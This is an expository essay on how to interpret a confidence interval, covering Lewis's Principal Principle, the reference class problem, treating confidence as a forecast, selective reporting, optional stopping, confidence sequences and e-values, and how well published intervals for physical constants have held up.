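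The best-known statement of the idea is the Principal Principle, which comes from David Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. It links credence, which is a person's degree of belief, to chance, which is an objective probability in the world. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) gives it in symbols, which amount to

P₀( A | the chance of A is x, and E ) = x, if E is admissible for A.

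Here A is an outcome such as heads, E is whatever else the person learns, and P₀ is the person's credence before any evidence. So someone who knows that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of heads should be 50 per cent sure of heads, unless E gives information about the result beyond that chance.

Evidence is inadmissible if it bears on the outcome other than through its chance. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* gives the example of a reliable crystal ball that shows the coin landing heads. Anyone who has looked into it should be nearly certain of heads, although the chance is still 50 per cent. Ordinary evidence can be inadmissible too. Suppose a trustworthy witness says that nine of today's ten tosses, including the one at noon, landed heads. We should then be about 90 per cent sure that the noon toss landed heads, even if we are as sure as before that the chance of heads just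 before noon was 50 per cent.

The example also shows how the principle applies to a past event. For Lewis, the chance of a past outcome is 0 or 1, much as Neyman said of a realised interval. But we can apply the principle to the chance just before the toss, and someone who has learned nothing inadmissible since then should still be 50 per cent sure of heads. They can consistently hold that belief while accepting "0 or 1" as a statement about chance.

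Some philosophers say that if the laws of physics fix how a coin will land, its chance of heads was already 0 or 1 before the toss. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* contrasts this view with one that allows chances between 0 and 1 even in such a world. The stricter view would be a problem for Neyman, because researchers often draw samples with a computer program whose starting number fixes its output. On that view, the interval would not have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value, even before sampling.

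A further question is whether a coverage probability counts as a chance in Lewis's sense. *Infinite frequency principles of direct inference* (2022) argues that frequency rules based on Lewis's principle run into problems with the definition of chance, and proposes a rule that doesn't use chance.

### When the endpoints are evidence

Before the researcher draws the 25 pupils, the interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the regional mean μ, and by the Principal Principle the researcher should be 95 per cent sure that it will. Once the data give an interval from 48.08 to 55.92, the claim that the interval contains μ becomes the claim that μ lies between those two numbers. People can know things about μ from sources other than the sample, so the endpoints may be inadmissible evidence.

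Suppose a hospital scale shows a baby's weight to within 200 grams 95 times in 100, and otherwise shows a figure picked at random between 0 and 10 kilograms. "The reading plus or minus 200 grams" is then a confidence procedure with a level of about 95 per cent. A reading of 9.2 kilograms gives an interval from 9.0 to 9.4, and because almost no newborn weighs that much, a nurse can be practically certain that the interval is wrong. A reading of 3.4 kilograms gives an interval from 3.2 to 3.6. If newborns average 3.4 kilograms with a standard deviation of 0.5, an interval from that reading is right more than 99 per cent of the time. The procedure succeeds about 95 per cent of the time over all readings, but a nurse who has seen the reading should almost always be either more sure or less sure than that.

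Someone who knew nothing about the weight of babies could not make these corrections, and defenders of direct inference say that such a person should stay 95 per cent sure. In Kyburg's theory, ignorance of μ alone would give any claim about it a probability ranging from 0 to 1, and the known success rate overrides this because it is more precise.

Bayesians reply that ignorance of this kind is hard to make sense of. For one reading x with a normal error of standard deviation 1, no prior with a total probability of 1 gives the interval x ± 1.96 a probability of exactly 95 per cent for every x. The laboratory's prior, for example, gives 99 per cent for a reading of 0 and 48 per cent for a reading of 4. So no such prior describes the state of mind of a person who would stay at 95 per cent whatever the endpoints turned out to be. Bayesians take this as a reason to reject that state of mind, while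 Kyburg would say it shows only that a single prior cannot represent ignorance. In practice, the disagreement matters little if the researcher's knowledge of μ is weak compared with the data, but it matters a great deal in a case like the 9.2-kilogram baby.

### The reference class problem

Direct inference also requires us to choose the class whose rate we use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. A man who wants to know the probability that he will live to 80 belongs to the class of men, the class of smokers, the class of people whose parents lived past 90, and many others, and each has its own survival rate.

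Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that gives real guidance about what to believe, though most people regard it as a problem for frequentists. He thinks that part of the problem disappears if we treat all probabilities as conditional, so that the man has one probability of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given his parents' ages, but no unconditional probability of reaching 80. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which probability the man should go by.

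The interval from 48.08 to 55.92 also belongs to many classes.

| Class | Share of its intervals that contain μ |
|---|---|
| All intervals the procedure gives | 95% |
| Those with a sample mean above 50 | 95% if μ is 50, 63% if μ is 47 |
| Those with exactly these endpoints | 0% or 100% |

Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest class here is the one in the bottom row, but nobody who needs the interval knows which of its two figures is right. The middle class's rate depends on μ, which is also unknown. That leaves the 95 per cent, the only known rate. When two classes overlap and their rates disagree, Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion until one has data about the overlap. Fisher tried to solve the same problem for samples with his recognisable subsets and ancillary statistics, and Cox with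 his rule for conditioning on ancillary statistics. Sosa and colleagues note that statisticians still have no universally accepted principle for what to condition on.

We probably can't find a general solution. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that nobody with finite data and computation could find, or even check, predictions that would remain correct however one divided up the cases. It also finds that someone who makes very many predictions can use statistical tools to reduce the problem, though not to solve it for any one individual.

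### The same model with more or less information

Scott Lee, in the first of two papers from February 2026, argues that 95 per cent and "0 or 1" are compatible because both are probabilities from the same model. The first is conditional only on someone having used the procedure, and the second is also conditional on the data and the true value. Lee holds that the mathematics does not require a researcher to switch to the second once the data exist, since the researcher does not know the true value.

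He compares this to a flu test that detects 75 per cent of cases and correctly clears 98 per cent of people without flu, in a group where 10 per cent of patients have flu. Of 1,000 patients, 75 have flu and test positive, and another 18 test positive without having it. A positive result is right for 75 patients out of 93, or 81 per cent. Physicians use this figure, the test's positive predictive value, every day. A physician who insisted that a patient either has flu or does not, and that no probability between 0 and 1 applies, would have no basis for deciding whether to prescribe an antiviral.

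The example is a good argument against allowing only probabilities of 0 or 1, but it gives little support for 95 per cent. The flu test is right for 75 patients who have flu and for 882 of the 900 who don't, so its overall success rate is 95.7 per cent. That rate resembles a confidence level, but the physician doesn't use it. She uses 81 per cent because she has seen that the result is positive, and she could calculate that figure only because she knew how common flu was. A confidence interval doesn't include any such information about μ.

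Lee also argues that a strict ban on intermediate probabilities would leave simple questions unanswered. Suppose someone has computed one 95 per cent interval and asks how likely it is that both this interval and the next one contain the true value. Before any data, the answer was 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. Under the ban it is now either 95 per cent or 0, and nobody knows which. Someone with a thousand finished intervals would have no figure for how many contain the true value. A follower of Neyman could answer that "about 950" is still a good forecast from the procedure's record, though the actual number is fixed and unknown. This is consistent, but it uses the 95 per cent to form an expectation about finished intervals, which is close to what Lee wants.

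Lee's most ambitious argument concerns samples that recur. Suppose only finitely many samples are possible, and researchers keep drawing them for ever. Every possible sample will then recur repeatedly, including the one they have just observed. When it does, the researchers already know what the endpoints will be, yet under the model that trial still has a 95 per cent coverage probability, like every other. He concludes that knowing the endpoints cannot be what reduces the probability to 0 or 1.

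This argument fails because a trial picked out by its data is not like every other trial. Each roll of a fair die has a one-in-six chance of being a six, but the next roll that lands on six is certain to be one. In the same way, the 500th sample has a 95 per cent chance of giving an interval that contains μ, but the next sample with a mean of 54.3 does not have that chance. Every sample with that mean gives the interval from 50.38 to 58.22, which misses μ if μ is 50. As Neyman said, the coverage among the trials that match the observed data is 0 or 100 per cent.

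Lee's closing rule of thumb is to use information from after the trial only if it reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Knowing that the covered coin has been tossed doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the probability stays at one half. The rule is sensible, but whether an interval's endpoints reduce uncertainty depends on what the researcher knows about μ, as it did for the nurse with the scale.

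### Confidence as a forecast

In the companion paper, Lee treats the 95 per cent as a forecast. Suppose a researcher has to state a probability that a particular interval contains θ, and an umpire who knows θ then scores the answer. What probability should the researcher state?

Weather forecasters face a similar test, and meteorologists and statisticians have devised scoring rules for it. One of the simplest is the Brier score. If the forecast is q, the score is (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it does not, so low scores are good. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the actual probability. The Brier score has this property. If the event has probability p, the average score is

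p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q equals p.

For a 95 per cent interval, p is 0.95 whatever θ is. A researcher who always says 95 per cent gets an average penalty of 0.0475, and one who always says 100 per cent gets 0.05. The difference looks small, but the logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 100 per cent the first time an interval misses. Lee reads Neyman's instruction to state that θ lies between the limits as a forecast of 100 per cent, and concludes that 95 per cent scores better. Neyman could object that the statement was a way of acting, not a forecast, and that a clinic can treat a patient as though an interval were right without being certain that it is.

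Lee proves that the stated level is the best constant forecast, meaning the best of those that give the same number whatever the data are. This is much weaker than being the best forecast overall. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, the best constant forecast is a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, but anyone who checks the sky each morning can do better.

In the example of the laboratory with a normal prior, suppose many laboratories have values of θ that follow the prior. Always forecasting 95 per cent then scores 0.0475, while forecasting the posterior probability that the interval contains θ scores about 0.041. But for a laboratory where θ is 4, the posterior forecast scores about 0.3, far worse than the constant. Lee acknowledges that a forecast that varies with the data will usually do better for some values of θ and worse for others, and that choosing among such forecasts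 requires something more, such as a prior. He adds, correctly, that the stated level is the best constant forecast under every prior, but a researcher who has a prior has no reason to keep the forecast constant.

Lee illustrates the forecast with a shell game based on the Monty Hall problem. A street performer puts a note with a range of dollar amounts under each of three cups and writes down a hidden amount that falls in exactly one of the ranges. The player picks a cup. The performer removes a losing cup from the other two, tossing a coin if both are losers, and lets the player switch. Switching wins two times in three. The player switches, turns over both cups, and finds $30 to $50 under the new one and $10 to $29 under the old one. According to Lee, the player's probability of having the right cup is still two thirds, even though the player has now seen both ranges.

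That is correct only if the player has no idea which amounts the performer is likely to hide. The performer pays out the hidden amount when the player wins, so he may prefer small ones. If he is twice as likely to hide an amount in the lower range as in the higher one, the two cups are equally likely to be right. If he is four times as likely, switching wins only one time in three. Whether the ranges are admissible evidence therefore depends on what the player knows about the performer's choices.

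### Better forecasts from the data

Sometimes a researcher can improve on the constant forecast without a prior. Suppose T is a feature of the data and, among samples with T = t, the coverage is the same number g(t) whatever θ is. By Lee's theorem, forecasting g(t) then gets a better average score than any other forecast based on T alone, at every value of θ. The proof applies the argument for the constant forecast within each group of samples that share a value of T. Under the Brier score, the improvement over the constant forecast equals the variance of g(T), so it is large when coverage differs greatly between groups.

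In the lost submarine example, the distance d between the bubbles is such a feature. The interval between them contains the hatch with probability d/(10 − d) if d is below 5 metres, and with certainty otherwise. Lee simulated 100,000 pairs of bubbles in each of about 100 settings, with different hatch positions and hull lengths. He also tried forecasts based on the width w of the narrowed interval, which leaves out positions where the hatch cannot be. Given w, that interval contains the hatch with probability w/5.

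| What the forecaster goes by | Forecast | Score in Lee's simulation | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and always says "it covers" | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The stated level | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Width of the narrowed interval | w/5 | 0.170 | 0.167 |
| Distance between the bubbles | d/(10 − d), or 1 from 5 m | 0.117 | 0.114 |
| Position of the hatch | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

The narrowed interval estimates the hatch's position better, but its width is a poorer guide to whether it contains the hatch. Morey and colleagues showed that a narrowed interval half a metre wide contains the hatch either 5 per cent of the time or always, depending on the distance between the bubbles. Someone who knows only the width has to weight the two cases by how often each occurs, which gives 10 per cent.

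Lee uses the same approach to answer Morey and colleagues, who had argued that two nested intervals cannot both have a 50 per cent probability of containing the hatch, because that would leave no probability for the gap between them. Lee simulated the narrowed interval alongside another valid 50 per cent interval, which has the same centre and is always about 2.9 metres wide. The hatch was in the gap about 17 per cent of the time, with the narrowed interval on the outside in half of those cases. This happens because neither interval has a 50 per cent success rate once we know which is wider. When the narrowed interval is the wider one, it contains the hatch about 79 per cent of the time and the other interval about 58 per cent. When it is the narrower one, it contains the hatch about 29 per cent of the time and the other interval 44 per cent. Lee's answer therefore supports Morey and colleagues'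 main point that nobody who has seen both intervals can go on giving each of them 50 per cent.

Lee himself calls the theorem's condition very strong and says it will fail in most real problems, in which case he would return to the stated level. When the condition does hold, it may hold for two features that give different answers. Suppose a kit reports whether a sample is of type A or type B and is right 80 per cent of the time. Two factories each make half the kits, and two laboratories use equal numbers of kits from each factory.

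| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Both laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory 1 | 95% if A, 85% if B | 75% if A, 85% if B | 85% |
| Factory 2 | 75% if A, 85% if B | 75% if A, 65% if B | 75% |
| Both factories | 85% | 75% | 80% |

Laboratory 2 uses a kit from factory 1. Kits from that factory are right 85 per cent of the time and kits in that laboratory 75 per cent of the time, whichever type the sample is. Both figures satisfy the theorem, and the two forecasts score equally well on average. The laboratory can't use the rate for this combination of factory and laboratory instead, because that rate is 75 per cent for type A and 85 per cent for type B, and the type is what the laboratory wants to find out. This is the reference class problem again, and Lee says he is not trying to solve the general problem of choosing among refinements.

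### One draw instead of many

Other writers think the problem lies in the idea of repetition. Sprenger (2008), in *Statistical Inference Without Frequentist Justifications*, argues that long-run properties do not justify an inference from the data in hand, and proposes an "artefactual" interpretation of probability to connect statistical calculations with rational decisions. Vos and Holbert (2022), in *Frequentist statistical inference without repeated sampling*, keep frequentist methods but interpret them without repetition.

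They imagine an urn that contains the interval for every possible sample from a population. If the model is right, 95 per cent of these intervals contain the true value. Drawing a sample at random amounts to drawing one interval from the urn, so the 95 per cent is a proportion of the intervals in the urn, and nobody has to imagine repeated draws. People reason this way about poker. In a televised final in 2018, the announcer gave a player a 14 per cent chance of winning because 6 of the 44 unseen cards would help him, and viewers did not need to picture the hand being dealt thousands of times to understand the figure.

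The urn has a clear advantage when an experiment can't be repeated. Vos and Holbert describe a trial that randomly assigned 60 patients to two treatments. Results were good for 25 of 30 patients on one treatment and 17 of 30 on the other, and the 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.01 to 16.0. Nobody can assign the same patients again, because treatment has changed them, but we can easily list all the assignments that were possible on the day. Prosper reaches a similar result with his boxes of experiments. If we imagine someone picking our experiment at random from its box, the probability that its interval contains the true value is the coverage probability of the box.

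Vos and Holbert also say that the reference class problem generally does not affect statistical methods, because these concern populations and not individuals. This is hard to accept, because the individual here is the sample, which can belong to several classes with different success rates, as in the submarine example. If we replace the long run with an urn, the researcher must still choose between the urn of all intervals and a smaller urn of intervals like the one observed.

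Vos and Holbert (2022) do not try to turn the success rate into a degree of belief. They treat confidence as a technical term, distinct from probability. To be 95 per cent confident that a quantity is above some limit means that either it is above the limit or the sample was among the most extreme 5 per cent. Vos (2025), in *Random Variables aren't Random*, builds on this either-or reasoning, which goes back to Fisher. In his example, a lottery that draws four balls numbered 0 to 7 cannot produce a total of 29, so a total of 29 proves that it came from some other lottery. A total of 28 is possible, but only one draw in 4,096 gives it, so either it came from another lottery or something very rare has happened. This reasoning leaves open how sure to be of either, much as Bowley's objection to Neyman did in 1934.

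Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable method. Philosophers usually take this to imply externalism, the position that the justification can lie outside anything the believer is aware of. In *Frequentist Statistics as Internalist Reliabilism*, Hanti Lin (2024) argues that frequentist statistics is reliabilist without being externalist. If so, a researcher who understands the procedure can be aware of what justifies the inference. This is a better defence of Neyman's rule than saying that it usually works, but a justification does not by itself give a number for how sure to be.

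Vos and Holbert go furthest towards giving that number in an earlier version of their article, *Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling* (2019). A professor buys all 1,000 tickets in a three-digit lottery and puts 20 in each of 50 envelopes, one per student. On Tuesday, the day before the draw, a student called Bob says his envelope has a 1 in 50 chance of holding the winning ticket. On Thursday, with the envelopes still sealed, he says the same. Vos and Holbert see no reason to correct him. By analogy, they say that giving a computed interval a 95 per cent chance of containing the population mean "warrants caution rather than correction".

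The caution is that further information can change the probability. Once another student opens an envelope, Bob's chance becomes either 1 in 49 or 0. Likewise, they say, we can no longer make the 95 per cent statement once we have a second interval from the same population.

Bob is right, but a realised interval is more like an envelope that he has opened without knowing the winning number. He can see his 20 tickets, as the researcher can see the endpoints. His chance is still 1 in 50, because the lottery machine makes every number equally likely to win. If he had learned that the machine favoured low numbers, the numbers on his tickets would have been evidence about whether he had won. Bob knows how likely each number is to win, but the researcher has no known distribution for the unknown quantity.

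## Stopping, selection and the intervals that reach print

The researcher with the interval from 48.08 to 55.92 planned a sample of 25 pupils, drew it, and reported the result. For many published intervals, authors choose which results to mention after seeing them, and may decide when to stop collecting data after seeing some of it. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, looked at results from 326,060 abstracts in MEDLINE, a database of medical research. They converted each result to a z-score, the estimate divided by its standard error. A z-score between −1.96 and 1.96 means the 95 per cent interval contains zero, the value for no effect. Few of the abstracts gave a result in that range.

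### What a filter does to coverage

Suppose a journal prints a 95 per cent interval only if it excludes zero. Let θ be the true effect, measured in standard errors, and let x be the estimate, which is normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1. The interval is x ± 1.96, so the journal prints it if x is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Take θ = 1. The interval contains θ if x is between −0.96 and 2.96. The journal prints such an interval only if x is also above 1.96, so x has to fall between 1.96 and 2.96, which has probability 0.1435. The probability that the journal prints the interval at all is 0.1701. The coverage among printed intervals is therefore

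0.1435 / 0.1701 = 0.84.

The same calculation for other effects gives the rest of the table.

| True effect, in standard errors | Share of intervals printed | Coverage among printed intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 60% |
| 1 | 17% | 84% |
| 2 | 52% | 95% |
| 3 | 85% | 97% |

The top row needs no calculation, since an interval that excludes zero cannot contain a true effect of zero. When the true effect is 3 standard errors, the filter raises coverage slightly because it removes all the intervals that miss by being too low.

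A bettor who bet against every printed interval would lose money if θ were 3, so the filter does not produce a relevant subset. By the theorem on fixed-width intervals, no other betting strategy could guarantee a gain either. This does not help readers much in a field where most true effects are small. How much the filter matters depends on the size of the effects researchers study, and the interval itself gives little information about that.

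### Intervals that allow for the filter

Fisher and Cox would count only repetitions like the one in hand. Here those are the repetitions that the journal would have printed, and *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) defines conditional coverage for selected intervals in this way. To build such an interval, one tests each candidate value of θ as Neyman did, but uses only the printable estimates. A value stays in the interval if

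0.025 ≤ P( X ≤ x | X is above 1.96 or below −1.96, θ ) ≤ 0.975.

For an estimate of 2.2, the ordinary interval runs from 0.24 to 4.16. The conditional interval, which allows for the fact that the journal printed the result because the ordinary interval excluded zero, runs from −0.62 to 3.74 and so includes zero. For an estimate of 3, the conditional interval still just includes zero, running from −0.02 to 4.94. The correction is modest for an estimate of 4, where the ordinary interval runs from 2.04 to 5.96 and the conditional one from 1.65 to 5.96. Among printed results, the conditional intervals contain θ 95 per cent of the time, whatever θ is.

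This calculation works only if we know how the result was selected. We would need a different one if the journal prints some results that are not significant, or if the author tried several analyses first.

Chen and colleagues use published results to estimate how large the effects in medical studies tend to be. In one of their example trials, a treatment to remove a resistant bacterium reduced the hazard of infection, with a hazard ratio of 0.70, a 95 per cent interval from 0.52 to 0.96 and a z-score of −2.22. They conclude that an estimate between −1.49 and −1.39 on the z-score scale, or a hazard ratio of about 0.8, would have a smaller average error. They also estimate a probability of 31 to 33 per cent that an exact repeat of the trial would be significant in the same direction.

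Their model also shows that the need for a correction depends on how the selection happens. If each team runs one study and drops the idea when the result is not significant, a Bayesian who knew the distribution of true effects would need no correction, because the posterior already accounts for the estimate, which determines whether the team published. The Bayesian does have to correct for the selection if each team repeats the same study until it gets a significant result and publishes only that one, because such a result would eventually turn up whatever the effect.

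Chen and colleagues assume the first kind of selection. They also assume that a z-score of at least 2.1 in either direction is equally likely to appear in an abstract whatever its size. They accept that this is a strong assumption, and it fails if researchers calculate twenty z-scores and report only the largest.

### Many intervals at once

Some researchers estimate thousands of quantities in one study, such as the activity of every gene in a tissue, and report intervals for the few that stand out. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli observed in 2005 that researchers commonly leave such intervals at their ordinary level, in a passage that *Selective Confidence Intervals for Martingale Regression Model* (2020) quotes. They proposed controlling the false coverage rate instead. If a researcher reports R intervals and V of them miss, this is

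FCR = the average over samples of V / max(R, 1).

In the method described in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008), a researcher who starts with m quantities, reports R of them and wants a false coverage rate of at most q gives each reported interval a confidence level of 1 − Rq/m. With 20 quantities, 5 reported and q at 5 per cent, the level is 98.75 per cent, and each interval extends 2.50 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

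It is easy to see why this works when the estimates are independent and the selection rule is simple. Take one of the m quantities, and suppose that whenever the researcher reports it, the other estimates determine how many are reported in total. Its interval misses with probability at most Rq/m, and a miss adds 1/R to the proportion. On average, then, this quantity adds at most

(Rq/m) × (1/R) = q/m,

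and all m quantities together add at most q.

*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) tests the method on 10,000 simulated cases. The true effect is zero in nine tenths of them, and in the rest it comes from a normal distribution with mean −3 and standard deviation 1. Selecting z-scores below −2.77 leaves 566 cases, so the method sets each interval's level at 99.7 per cent, which extends it about 3 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The guarantee holds, but the intervals are wide. For a z-score of −5 the method gives −7.99 to −2.01, while someone who knew how the simulation generated the effects would give about −5.39 to −2.61.

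Controlling the false coverage rate also guarantees little about any single interval. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) points out that the method achieves the right average by covering too rarely for the top-ranked estimates, which people care about most, and too often for those in the middle. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* notes that the intervals become narrower as a researcher reports more of them, which encourages reporting extra ones.

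The method also does not help a journal that prints single studies. With one quantity, the formula gives the ordinary 95 per cent interval. If the true effect is zero and the journal prints only significant results, every printed interval is wrong. The false coverage rate is still only 5 per cent, because the 95 in 100 studies that go unprinted count as having no errors.

Medical journals often print a warning instead of requiring adjusted intervals. *The NEJM Issues New Guidelines on Statistical Reporting* (2019) quotes the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s rule for a trial's secondary results when no correction for multiple analyses was planned. Authors may give 95 per cent intervals but no p-values, and must state that the widths are unadjusted and that the inferences "may not be reproducible". The post complains that the journal protects the meaning of the p-value but not that of the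 confidence level. The complaint is fair, because the p-value and the interval come from the same calculation and selection affects both.

### Stopping when the data look good

Two researchers report the same 25 measurements. One had planned to take 25, while the other computed a 95 per cent interval after every fifth measurement and would have stopped as soon as it excluded zero. Their intervals are identical, but their procedures have different coverage.

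Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated in 1969 how often someone who keeps testing at the 5 per cent level as data accumulate will reject a true hypothesis. For normal data with a known standard deviation and equally spaced looks, the rate is 8.3 per cent with two looks, 14.2 per cent with five, 19.3 per cent with ten, 24.8 per cent with twenty and 32.0 per cent with fifty. The rate for two looks is less than double the rate for one because both looks use the first batch of data. With unlimited looks, rejection is certain. If the true mean is zero, a researcher who looks up to five times and stops at the first rejection therefore reports a 95 per cent interval that misses it 14.2 per cent of the time.

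*Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting* (Shafer, 2023) traces the term "optional stopping" to Joseph Greenwood, a mathematician at Duke University who wanted to adjust the results of Joseph Rhine's research on extra-sensory perception. Rhine's laboratory stopped testing each subject once the success rate seemed significant and then combined the scores.

Clinical trials stop early for better reasons, usually to spare patients an inferior treatment, and their designers plan for it. With five looks at the data, for example, rejecting the null hypothesis only when the estimate is more than 2.41 standard errors from zero keeps the overall error rate at 5 per cent. But this stricter threshold does not guarantee that the 95 per cent interval will contain the true treatment effect 95 per cent of the time. *Conditional Inference for Secondary Outcomes Based on the Testing Result* (2025) simulates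 a million trials with one interim analysis to measure how often it does.

| What happened to the trial | Share of trials | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early as unlikely to succeed | 40.1% | 93.7% |
| Stopped early because the treatment seemed to work | 4.0% | 37.4% |
| Ran to the end, result not significant | 42.8% | 99.8% |
| Ran to the end, result significant | 13.1% | 89.4% |

The intervals from the two kinds of trial that found an effect contain the true value too rarely, and those are the trials doctors are most likely to act on. Average coverage over all the trials is about 93.5 per cent, which makes the procedure look nearly sound.

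For a Bayesian, by contrast, the second researcher's plans do not matter. The two researchers' 25 identical measurements give the same likelihood, so the same prior leads to the same posterior. If the prior is proper, credible intervals also contain the true value at their stated rate under any stopping rule, on average over the prior. But the rate is not guaranteed for a particular true value. If the mean is exactly zero, someone who can keep sampling forever will eventually get a credible interval that excludes zero. Neyman's approach avoids this by treating the stopping rule as part of the procedure, but then a reader cannot judge the interval without knowing the rule.

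### Intervals that hold at every look

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every observation, and its guarantee covers all of them at once. If Cₙ is the interval after n observations, the requirement is

P( Cₙ contains θ for every n = 1, 2, 3, … | θ ) ≥ 0.95

for every θ. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. A researcher can look after every measurement and stop for any reason, and the chance that the final interval misses is still at most 5 per cent.

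One way to construct such a sequence uses a gambler. Suppose measurements are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the gambler doubts that the mean is μ. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the mean is really μ + λ, at odds that would be fair if it were μ. After n measurements the capital is

exp( λS − nλ²/2 ),

where S is the sum of the measurements' deviations from μ. The gambler does not know which λ to choose, and so spreads the dollar over all of them, according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ρ. The total capital is then

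exp( ρ²S² / (2(1 + nρ²)) ) / √(1 + nρ²).

If μ is the true mean, these are fair bets. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that someone who makes fair bets with one dollar and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So we keep every μ against which the gambler has less than 20 dollars. In general, for an error rate α and a standard deviation σ, the interval after n measurements is the sample mean plus or minus

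σ × √( (1 + nρ²)/(n²ρ²) × ln( (1 + nρ²)/α² ) ).

The confidence sequence excludes the true mean only if the gambler betting against that mean reaches 1/α dollars, which happens with probability at most α.

With σ = 1, ρ = 1 and n = 25, the half-width is 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary interval. At 100 measurements it is 0.33 against 0.20, and at 1,000 it is 0.11 against 0.06. The researcher has to choose the tuning value ρ before seeing the data. ρ determines the sample sizes at which the intervals are tightest, but the choice is not critical, since even the best ρ for 25 measurements, about 0.57, reduces the half-width only to 0.61.

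Allowing the researcher to stop at any time makes the interval more than 50 per cent wider. A researcher who knows the sample size in advance has no reason to accept the extra width. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of intervals. If the true mean is zero and a researcher stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, every early stop produces a wrong interval, but at most 5 per cent of studies stop this way.

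### Choosing the level after seeing the data

Researchers may also want to choose the confidence level after seeing the data, because a 99 per cent interval looks more impressive than a 95 per cent one when the result is clear. Suppose someone reports a 99 per cent interval when it excludes zero and a 95 per cent interval otherwise. If the true effect is zero, every 99 per cent interval they report is wrong.

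Peter Grünwald, Aaditya Ramdas, Glenn Shafer and others have developed a theory of e-values, which can handle such choices. An e-value for a hypothesis is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The gambler's capital is an example. To build a 1 − α interval, one leaves out every θ whose e-value is at least 1/α. Because the e-value of the true θ is nonnegative and averages at most 1, it reaches 1/α at most a share α of the time, so the interval has the usual coverage.

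Now let the researcher choose α after seeing the data. Write α̂ for the choice, and E for the e-value of the true θ. If the interval misses, E is at least 1/α̂. If it does not miss, E is at least 0. So

(1 if the interval misses, 0 if not) / α̂ ≤ E

in every sample, and therefore the average of the left side is at most 1, however the researcher chose α̂.

Intervals built from e-values limit a weighted average of misses. A miss counts as 100 at the 99 per cent level, 20 at the 95 per cent level and 10 at the 90 per cent level, and a study that does not miss counts as 0. The average over all studies is at most 1. If the level is always 95 per cent, this reduces to ordinary coverage. Suppose instead that a researcher uses ordinary intervals, reporting the 99 per cent interval when it excludes zero and the 95 per cent interval otherwise. When the true effect is zero, the average is 0.01 × 100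 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8, which exceeds the limit. Even with e-values, there is no guarantee that 99 per cent of the intervals labelled "99 per cent" contain the true value.

E-values also help with selection. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a version of Benjamini and Yekutieli's method for intervals built from e-values. The survey reports that this method keeps the false coverage rate below the target for any selection rule and any dependence between the estimates. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that the method requires knowing which quantities the researcher selected, but not the selection rule. Stopped confidence sequences are already intervals built from e-values, so the method applies to them directly.

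An ordinary interval can also qualify after a conversion, but the conversion can make it much wider. A simple conversion turns a p-value p into the e-value 1/(2√p), which reaches 20 only when p is at most 0.000625. The resulting 95 per cent interval extends 3.42 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with the usual 1.96.

Shafer is most interested in what he calls optional continuation, where researchers decide whether to run another study, and what kind, after seeing the first. Meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, often depends on such decisions, and standard theory has had trouble with them. But a gambler can stake the winnings from one study on the next. If the first study turns 1 dollar into 5, and researchers run a second because the first looked promising, a fourfold gain on the second leaves the gambler with 20 dollars, the same as if both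 studies had been part of one plan.

Conditional intervals, confidence sequences and e-values all give guarantees about procedures, and those procedures can include more of what researchers do, such as filtering results or stopping early. Someone with one finished interval from any of these methods, like the researcher with the interval from 48.08 to 55.92, still needs an argument for applying the procedure's success rate to that interval.

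### How often published intervals were right

The guarantees also assume that the model is right, and nobody can check this by mathematics alone. It is hard to find out how often published intervals contain the true value, because that value is usually unknown. In physics, researchers can check earlier intervals against later measurements of the same constant, which are often much more precise.

Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2002) compares old measurements with later values. For example, Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge turned out fifteen years later to be off by three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Shlyakhter (1994) found that the 1961 recommended value for the electron's mass was 3.3 standard errors from the 1990 value.

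Henrion and Fischhoff measured how common this is with a "surprise index", the share of new results more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999, *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*). The index would be about 2 per cent if the errors were normal and the physicists had judged them correctly. For 306 estimates of particle properties, it was 7 per cent. In seven other sets, each with 14 to 40 estimates, it ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent. Hammitt and Shlyakhter summarise the range as about 10 to 40 per cent.

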